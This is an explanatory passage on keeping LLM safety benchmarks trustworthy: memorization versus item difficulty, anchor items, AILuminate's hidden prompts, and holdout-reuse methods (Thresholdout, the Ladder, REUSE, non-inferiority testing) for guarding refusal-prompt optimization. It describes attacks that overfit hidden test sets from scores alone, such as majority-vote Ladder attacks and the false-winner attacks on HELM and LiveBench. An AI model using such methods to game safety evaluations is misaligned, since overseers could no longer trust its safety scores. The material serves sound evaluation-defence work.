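On MLLMGuard, an existing collection of multimodal safety tests, all 17 models gave a smaller share of safe and responsible answers to new versions of the items than to the originals. The share fell from 40.4% to 24.7% for GPT-4o and from 56.4% to 51.9% for Claude Sonnet 4. Wang and colleagues suggest that models may have memorized the safe answers to the original items and that the new versions reduce this problem.

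The changes also make the items harder, so the drop does not establish memorization. For the main test, Wang and colleagues chose the changes that had the greatest effect in earlier trials, and one of those changes is a known attack style. In a separate comparison on a single model, simple image changes such as flipping lowered the share of safe answers by 3.7 points, replacing a few words lowered it by 13.3, and the strongest change lowered it by 23.1. To isolate memorization, researchers could apply the same changes to safety items written after the models' training. If the drop were as large on those items, difficulty would be the better explanation.

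Chen and colleagues include stable difficulty among their criteria for a good dynamic benchmark because, without it, nobody can tell whether a lower score comes from less familiar items or harder ones. They also note that there are no general measures of difficulty, although there are specialized ones for tasks such as logic puzzles. For safety prompts, the developer can at least run the seed prompt on both the old and new versions of the test set. If the seed and optimized prompts lose the same number of points, the optimization probably did not cause the drop.

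### Anchor items

Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies on evaluation and safety, argue that rotation makes results harder to compare over time unless the rules for writing items, the calibration of difficulty and a set of anchor items stay the same. Anchor items are requests that remain unchanged from one version to the next. The argument is about test design and does not rest on an experiment, but a small invented example shows why anchors help:

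| | 50 anchor items | 200 new items |
|---|---|---|
| January prompt on the January set | 96% | 94% |
| July prompt on the July set | 96% | 90% |

Refusal was 4 points worse on the new items, but both prompts did equally well on the anchors, so the difference is more likely due to harder requests in July than to a worse prompt. If so, the July rate corresponds to about 94% on the January scale.

This conclusion is weak with only 50 anchors, because each one counts for 2 points. If two anchors had come out differently, the adjustment could have been zero or 8 points instead of 4. The anchors also need to resemble the other requests. If they were all direct questions and the new items included many agent tasks, equal results on the anchors would be little evidence of how difficult the other items are.

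When the January prompt and the old model are still available, the developer should run them on the July set, which gives a direct comparison without adjustment. Anchors matter most when a provider has withdrawn the old model and only its earlier scores remain.

Anchors can also become a source of error because they are exposed longer than any other items. If the optimizer has learned about them, the July prompt might score 100% on the anchors but 90% on the new requests. The usual adjustment would then raise the July score as if the new set were much harder, even though the difference might come from overfitting. To limit this risk, the developer can keep anchors out of the search and replace a few in every version. Each version would still share some anchors with the one before it, but the shared anchors would change over time.

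Every test organization also has to decide whether to publish its items. Ulurmak and Kurban note that keeping items secret makes outside review harder, but publishing them shortens their useful life. They suggest combining stable anchors with new secret items, dated releases and regular checks by people. Publishing retired items would give outsiders something to examine without exposing the current test.

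### Hidden prompts in AILuminate

AILuminate is a public example of a safety benchmark with hidden items. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, lists 12,000 practice prompts and 12,000 private ones per language for version 1.0, covering 12 hazard categories. The private prompts form the official test, which MLCommons runs with its own evaluator. MLCommons says it keeps these prompts secret to prevent developers from "gaming" the benchmark by training on them.

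According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, several suppliers produced more than twice as many prompts as needed, and MLCommons divided them between the practice and official tests. If the division was random, the difference between the two scores measures the reuse gap for a developer who optimized on the practice prompts. It does not measure the shift gap, because both sets come from the same suppliers and follow the same hazard definitions. Jailbreaks have a separate benchmark.

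Developers can practice with an offline or an online test. The offline test uses practice prompts and an open evaluator, and developers may use it while they improve a system. According to MLCommons' *Technical Users*, the online test uses the private evaluator and a random selection of about half of the full prompt set, and it very closely approximates the official result. If this half includes official prompts, an optimizer that ran the online test repeatedly would fit part of the hidden test, even if it never received the text of a prompt. Hiding or rounding scores could reduce that risk.

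AILuminate can rotate its test set by replacing current prompts with reserve ones. MLCommons' *continuous prompt stewardship* (2026) reports that BenchRisk, an independent framework for judging benchmarks, gave AILuminate a longevity score of 75 out of 100, compared with a median of 5 across 26 benchmarks. This score is an assessment of how well the benchmark should hold up, not a measurement of how much developers have overfitted to it.

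A company with one support assistant cannot produce 12,000 secret prompts, but it can copy parts of the arrangement. It can write more test requests than it needs at the start, hold some back, and have a team that does not work on the assistant's prompt run the test with those.

### Problems that rotation leaves in place

New requests can have the same weaknesses as old ones. If a language model writes the company's requests every month and keeps using the same openly sinister words, a prompt that relies on those words will keep scoring well, even though no request appears twice. Chen and colleagues propose a collision rate to measure the overlap between two generated sets, but their rate counts only identical items, so it would be zero here. A better check is to have different people or a different model write some of the requests, and to include versions without the sinister words.

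A new test set can also be used for optimization. If the company runs its optimizer on every monthly version, it will have used 2,000 requests after ten months. Narrow rules are less effective against 2,000 requests than against 200, so the reuse gap will probably shrink. But the prompt may increasingly fit the habits of whoever writes the requests, and the shift gap could stay as large as before. Each version therefore needs its own sealed part, and some of the sealed requests should come from a source that is never used for optimization.

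Scoring errors also carry over from one version of the test set to the next. If the test software counts every reply that opens with an apology as a refusal, new requests will not correct that error. Deniz and colleagues found that two different judges ranked models on safety in nearly the same order, but they caution that the absolute scores depend on the judge. A developer who changes the judge and the requests at the same time cannot tell which caused a change in the refusal rate, so it is better to change one and rescore the old replies before changing the other.

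For prompts already in use, Lumer and colleagues suggest remeasuring the held-out gain on a schedule, with new topics and names, and checking the prompt for specific details each time. A rule that fits one name can keep scoring well as long as the test items use that name.

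## Limiting what the search learns from the suite

Few companies can write a new suite for every promotion, so most will reuse the same hidden requests. The optimizer can still overfit to those requests without seeing their text if it receives scores.

*The Ladder* shows how a contestant can overfit to a hidden list of labels, each 0 or 1, using only the scores. The contestant submits random guesses, keeps those that match more than half the labels, and combines them by majority vote. The combined guess does well on the labels used for scoring but no better than chance on all others. With *k* submissions and *n* labels, the false improvement is on the order of √(*k*/*n*), and rounding scores to five decimals does not prevent it. A prompt search that merges candidates because they happened to score well does something similar, though less efficiently.

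The remedies limit the information the search gets from each test. Some provide an imprecise score, some provide a score only occasionally, and others provide only a decision.

### The reusable holdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulated analyst with 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records. Each record had 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin toss, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. The analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in both sets and combined 500 of them into a classifier, which scored over 63% on the holdout records.

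Their remedy, Thresholdout, stands between the analyst and the holdout. For a prompt search, it would work like this:

1. The developer sets a threshold, such as 4 percentage points, and a budget for the number of times the hidden set may reveal a discrepancy.
2. For each candidate, Thresholdout computes the refusal rate on a set of open requests and on the hidden ones.
3. If the two rates differ by less than the threshold plus some random noise, it returns the open rate. The search learns only that the hidden rate is similar.
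4. If they differ by more, it returns the hidden rate with noise added and deducts one from the budget.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The noise makes each answer depend very little on any single hidden request. In the simulation, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting. In a second version with 20 informative attributes, the analyst still found a good classifier.

Thresholdout is a poor fit for a safety suite because the differences of interest are so small. With a 4-point threshold, it will usually return 99% for a candidate that scores 99% on the open requests and 97% on the hidden ones. Chance alone would often push the gap past a 2-point threshold, since the difference between scores on two independent sets of 200 requests has a standard error of about 2.2 points at a 95% refusal rate. The formal guarantee is also impractical. For 50 candidates, a budget of one, and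 errors of at most 5 points with 95% confidence, the theorem requires about five million hidden requests. Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their simulation and do not intend the theorem's values for direct use.

A second procedure, SparseValidate, returns only yes or no to questions such as whether a candidate has failed a check. It limits both the number of questions and the number of "yes" answers. With 50 questions and at most two "yes" answers, there are 1 + 50 + 1,225 = 1,276 possible sequences of answers, instead of about 10¹⁵ without that limit. The developer can then allow for every sequence by making each test correspondingly stricter.

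### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions, where contestants mainly need to know the best score so far. The host chooses a step size, such as 1 point, and treats each submission as follows:

1. Compute the submission's score on the hidden items.
2. If it beats the best released score by more than the step, release the new score, rounded to a multiple of the step.
3. Otherwise, repeat the old best score.

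A contestant whose entry is slightly better or worse than the record therefore cannot tell which it was. Only a limited number of large improvements are possible before the score reaches 100%, which limits how much contestants can learn about the hidden items. The worst-case error grows with the cube root of log(*kn*)/*n*, so the number of submissions matters much less than it does when the host releases every score.

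A second version doesn't require choosing a step size. Instead, the improvement must exceed the standard error of the difference between the new entry and the previous best. When Blum and Hardt ran their majority-vote attack on 4,000 hidden labels, this version's scores had only a small bias, while ordinary scores became badly inflated. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition, it produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle had, although there was little overfitting to correct.

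On the company's suite, this version would be lenient. A candidate that fixes one of the seed's ten failures and causes no new ones only equals the required margin, so its score stays hidden. A candidate that fixes two exceeds the margin, but when two equally good prompts differ on two requests, the new one has a one-in-four chance of doing better on both. The required margin corresponds to a significance level of about 15%. Blum and Hardt call this test mainly heuristic, because later entries may depend on the hidden items and because the test does not correct for repeated use. For the version with a fixed step, the worst-case bound for 50 candidates on 200 requests is over 50 points, regardless of the step size.

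### REUSE

Sun and colleagues designed REUSE for promotion decisions. It gives the search no scores at all, and it counts what the search could learn from the decisions themselves. Each round has five steps:

1. The optimizer writes *K* candidates. It may use any open data and all earlier promotion decisions.
2. Each candidate and the current prompt run on the same hidden suite.
3. For each candidate, REUSE counts the requests that the model refuses only with the candidate, *n*₊, and those that it refuses only with the current prompt, *n*₋.
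4. REUSE applies the coin-toss comparison described earlier, known as a paired sign test, to these counts. A candidate passes if the resulting probability is within its share of the error budget.
5. REUSE promotes the passing candidate with the largest net gain, or none if no candidate passes. The optimizer learns only this decision.

With α for the total risk of any false promotion, *t* for the round and *p* for the number of earlier promotions, the error allowance for one candidate is

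$$\delta_{t,p} = \frac{\alpha\, w\, v}{N}, \qquad w = \frac{1}{t(t+1)}, \qquad v = \frac{1}{(p+1)(p+2)}, \qquad N = K^{p+1}\binom{t-1}{p}$$

The weights *w* and *v* divide the total risk among rounds and numbers of promotions, and each set of weights adds up to 1. *N* is the number of comparisons that could arise at that point. For example, if each round has four candidates and the search reaches round ten after two promotions, those promotions could have fallen in the first nine rounds in 36 ways, with 16 possible choices of promoted candidates for each. Round ten has four new candidates to test, so *N* = 36 × 16 × 4 = 2,304.

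This count accounts for adaptive dependence. Once the seed, the open data and the optimizer's random choices are fixed, each history of decisions determines the next set of candidates. Somebody could in principle list every comparison before drawing the suite, so an ordinary test is valid for each one. With probability at least 1 − α, every promotion in the run is then a true improvement. REUSE can also use part of each allowance to compute a lower bound on the size of the gain, which it reserves for auditors and hides from the optimizer.

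The guarantee holds only if the suite did not influence the seed prompt or the open data. It also assumes that the items are independent, so near-duplicates would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

### The experiment with 2,000 items

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE in the forest-classification experiment described earlier, with up to eight proposed changes in each of 200 rounds. These are the results over 30 runs with 2,000 evaluation items:

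| Promotion rule | Promotions per run | False promotions, all runs | True gain | Overstatement of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the candidates | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 points | 0.43 points |
| Uncorrected 5% test | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 points | 0.31 points |
| Bonferroni-style test | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 points | 0.21 points |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 points | 0.05 points |

REUSE avoided false promotions without giving up progress. Its final programs were about as good as those from the simplest rule, so its advantage was that each decision was more reliable. A company that wants only the best final result might accept the 75 false promotions, but one that deploys every promoted safety prompt has more reason to avoid them. The uncorrected test is also a strong alternative, with only four false promotions in 30 runs, although it offers no guarantee.

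The large lead over the Bonferroni-style test, which uses the same threshold throughout, is harder to explain. If REUSE tested all eight candidates on the evaluation set and used half of each allowance for the sign test, it was more lenient than the Bonferroni-style test only until its first promotion or the end of the sixth round, whichever came first, and stricter after that. An early promotion may have given the search a better program to build on, but the size of the lead is still surprising. All of these results come from one classification task.

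### Ten failures are too few

The company's suite is much smaller, and its seed prompt already scores 95%. With α = 0.05, four candidates per round and half of each allowance for the sign test, a candidate would need this many fixes, assuming it causes no new failures:

| Round | Earlier promotions | Sign-test threshold | Fixes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 in 640 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 in 1,920 | 11 |
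| 2 | 1 | 1 in 23,040 | 15 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 in 35,200 | 16 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 in 122 million | 27 |

In round one, a candidate passes only if it fixes all ten failures. If it also causes one new failure, it needs 13 fixes. From round two on, a candidate needs at least eleven fixes, so even a perfect score is not enough. With the experiment's eight candidates per round, no candidate could pass even in round one.

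Sun and colleagues give an approximate formula for the smallest improvement that REUSE can reliably detect. If *d* is the share of requests on which the two prompts differ, it is

$$\Delta_{\min} = \sqrt{\frac{2d \ln(2/\delta_{t,p})}{n}}$$

For a candidate that fixes 3% of all requests and breaks 1%, *d* is 4% and the true gain is 2 points. The formula requires about 1,300 requests in round one and about 3,700 in round ten, after two promotions.

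*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar limit for agents that change their own prompts, code and tools. To be approved, a change must improve performance enough on tasks that the current agent fails, without changing performance too much on tasks that it already does well. The improvement must be greater than the maximum permitted change plus the measurement error, so a better prompt is harder to replace. If a prompt already has a 95% refusal rate, the improvement can be at most 5 points, and the permitted change and measurement error must total less than that.

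### Showing that refusal has not worsened

A company often wants to promote a prompt because it handles support tasks better. The safety suite then needs to show only that refusal has not become less reliable. REUSE's sign test cannot show this, because a candidate with exactly the same refusals as the current prompt fixes none of the current prompt's mistakes and so would fail the test in every round.

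Failing to find a drop is not sufficient either, since a small suite can easily miss one. The developer has to choose a tolerable loss *m* before testing and then try to reject the hypothesis that the true loss is at least that large:

$$H_0: R_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{current}} \le -m \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_1: R_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{current}} > -m$$

Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. It has a simple form when the candidate causes no new failures on the suite. If refusal had truly fallen by *m* or more, the candidate would have to break at least a share *m* of all requests, and the chance that none of these appeared among *n* independent requests would be at most (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The candidate passes if this number is no larger than the error allowance. Using the whole allowance for this test gives:

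| Situation | Error allowance | Smallest loss that 200 requests can rule out | Requests needed to rule out a 1-point loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single test | 5% | about 1.5 points | 299 |
| REUSE round 1, four candidates | 1 in 320 | about 2.8 points | 574 |
| REUSE round 10 after two promotions | 1 in 61 million | about 8.6 points | 1,784 |

If there are new failures, the developer needs a lower confidence limit for the change in the refusal rate and promotes the candidate only if this limit is above −*m*. Sun and colleagues provide such a limit for REUSE, although they consider only thresholds of zero or more and leave safety measures to future work. Their count of decision histories does not depend on the sign of the threshold, so it should also apply to negative thresholds. The limit is fairly cautious. Even if a candidate's outcomes on 200 requests all match the current prompt's, a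 single test at the 5% level could rule out only losses larger than about 4.1 percentage points.

Small losses can also add up over repeated promotions. If each new prompt may be up to 1 point worse than the previous one, ten promotions could lose 10 points without any test failing. Comparing every candidate with the original seed prevents this. Sun and colleagues already compare directly with the starting system as a second measure of total progress, and the same comparison could serve as the safety check.

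### Several scores at once

A developer may want more detail than one refusal rate, such as separate rates for fraud, self-harm and weapons, and a score for support tasks. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that reporting more detail can weaken the Ladder's protection.

The Ladder works because large new records on a single score are rare. With several scores, a candidate can be the best under some weighting of them even if its average is mediocre. One prompt might lead on fraud, another on self-harm, and a third on a mixture of the two. A result is non-dominated, or on the Pareto frontier, if no earlier entry is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. If the host releases every non-dominated result, many more entries reveal information about the hidden items.

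With a fixed number of criteria, the test set needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. When the number of criteria is on the order of that logarithm, the required size grows with the square root of the number of submissions, as fast as it would if the host answered every adaptive question. In the worst case, this is true even if the host names only the approximate winner under each weighting.

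Allouah and Duchi also ran attacks on saved results from four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria. Each entry combined two existing models by sending some questions to one and the rest to the other, at first at random. The attack then built a final entry from the combinations that had done well. A false winner is a final entry that ranks first on the reused items but not on held-out ones:

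| Benchmark | False winners, non-dominated results released | False winners, single-score records released |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 100% | 61.2% |
| Average | 95.2% | 48.5% |

These were deliberate attacks, with 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the others. The two models were chosen because their errors complemented each other, which made false progress easier. An ordinary prompt search tests far fewer candidates and is not designed to exploit the scoring, so the table is weak evidence of how often such a search would produce a false winner, a question Allouah and Duchi leave open.

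The single-score condition was also weaker than the actual Ladder, because it released every new record, however small the improvement. Requiring an improvement of more than 0.5 points on HELM Capabilities reduced the false-winner rates to 66.8% and 8.4%. Larger margins reduced them further but could hide real improvements.

The result matters for GEPA because GEPA keeps candidates that lead on at least one item, so every item in the selection set acts as a separate criterion and influences which prompts the search revises. A developer who wants the Ladder to protect a suite should therefore keep that suite out of GEPA's selection set and fix one weighting of the safety categories in advance. The fixed weighting reduces the problem to a single score, however many categories there are.

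### The cost of withholding feedback

An optimizer such as GEPA relies on much of the information that these procedures withhold. Agrawal and colleagues designed it on the premise that an optimizer can learn more from a compiler's error message or a grader's explanation than from the resulting score. Across six tasks, GEPA did 6% better on average than a reinforcement learning method that learns from scores alone, while running the model up to 35 times less often. The comparison does not isolate the benefit of learning from text, because GEPA also rewrites prompts while the other method changes the model's weights.

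More direct evidence comes from a small comparison by Lumer and colleagues, in which the research agent's average held-out gain disappeared when the search received only a number as feedback. A safety search would probably do worse too, because a bare failure result doesn't show whether the model helped to impersonate a bank, missed an indirect request or refused too many ordinary customers.

In contrast, the agents that Bertran and colleagues restricted to one bit per attempt did as well as those that received scores. Those agents still had a large open training set to learn from. The proposer in Sun and colleagues' experiment likewise had 20,000 development examples outside the guarded evaluation set. These results suggest that an optimizer needs detailed feedback from some items, but not from the items used to decide promotion.

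### Open items and a guarded suite

The practical compromise is to let the optimizer learn freely from an open development set and to base promotion on a separate guarded suite. The company could use its existing 200 requests as the open set, since the seed prompt may already have been tuned on them. GEPA would receive full feedback on these requests and could run as many rounds as the company's budget allows.

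Only the winner of each complete search would go to the guarded suite. The test software would return only "promote" or "reject" to the optimizer and to the people who edit the prompt. The whole search then counts as one round with one candidate, however many prompts it tried on the open items. This makes REUSE less strict. With *K* = 1, the first round needs eight fixes instead of ten, and round ten, after two promotions, needs 21 instead of 27.

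A prompt intended to improve support work could be required to do better on guarded support tasks and also pass the non-inferiority test against the seed on the guarded harmful requests. The company would divide the total error risk between the two tests and return only one decision for both, because telling the optimizer which test failed would reveal more and increase the number of possible histories.

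The guarded safety suite would still need many more than 200 requests. Suppose the company ran ten rounds, accepted only candidates that caused no new failures, and allowed a 5% total risk of missing a 1-point loss in any round. About 1,620 requests would then be enough for any pattern of promotions. With a fresh suite for every decision and the same total risk, the company would need 528 requests each time, or 5,280 in all. Reuse therefore reduces the number of requests by about two thirds in this example.

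However, the condition of no new failures is hard to meet. A candidate that breaks only one request in a thousand on average has about a 20% chance of causing no failures among 1,620. To accept such candidates regularly, the company would need a larger suite, a wider margin, or fewer promotion decisions. A company that updates its prompt only once or twice a year may find a fresh sealed set simpler than REUSE.

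The guarded suite protects against false conclusions only about the source it came from. To cover agent tasks, the company has to include them in the suite or test them separately with a share of the error budget.
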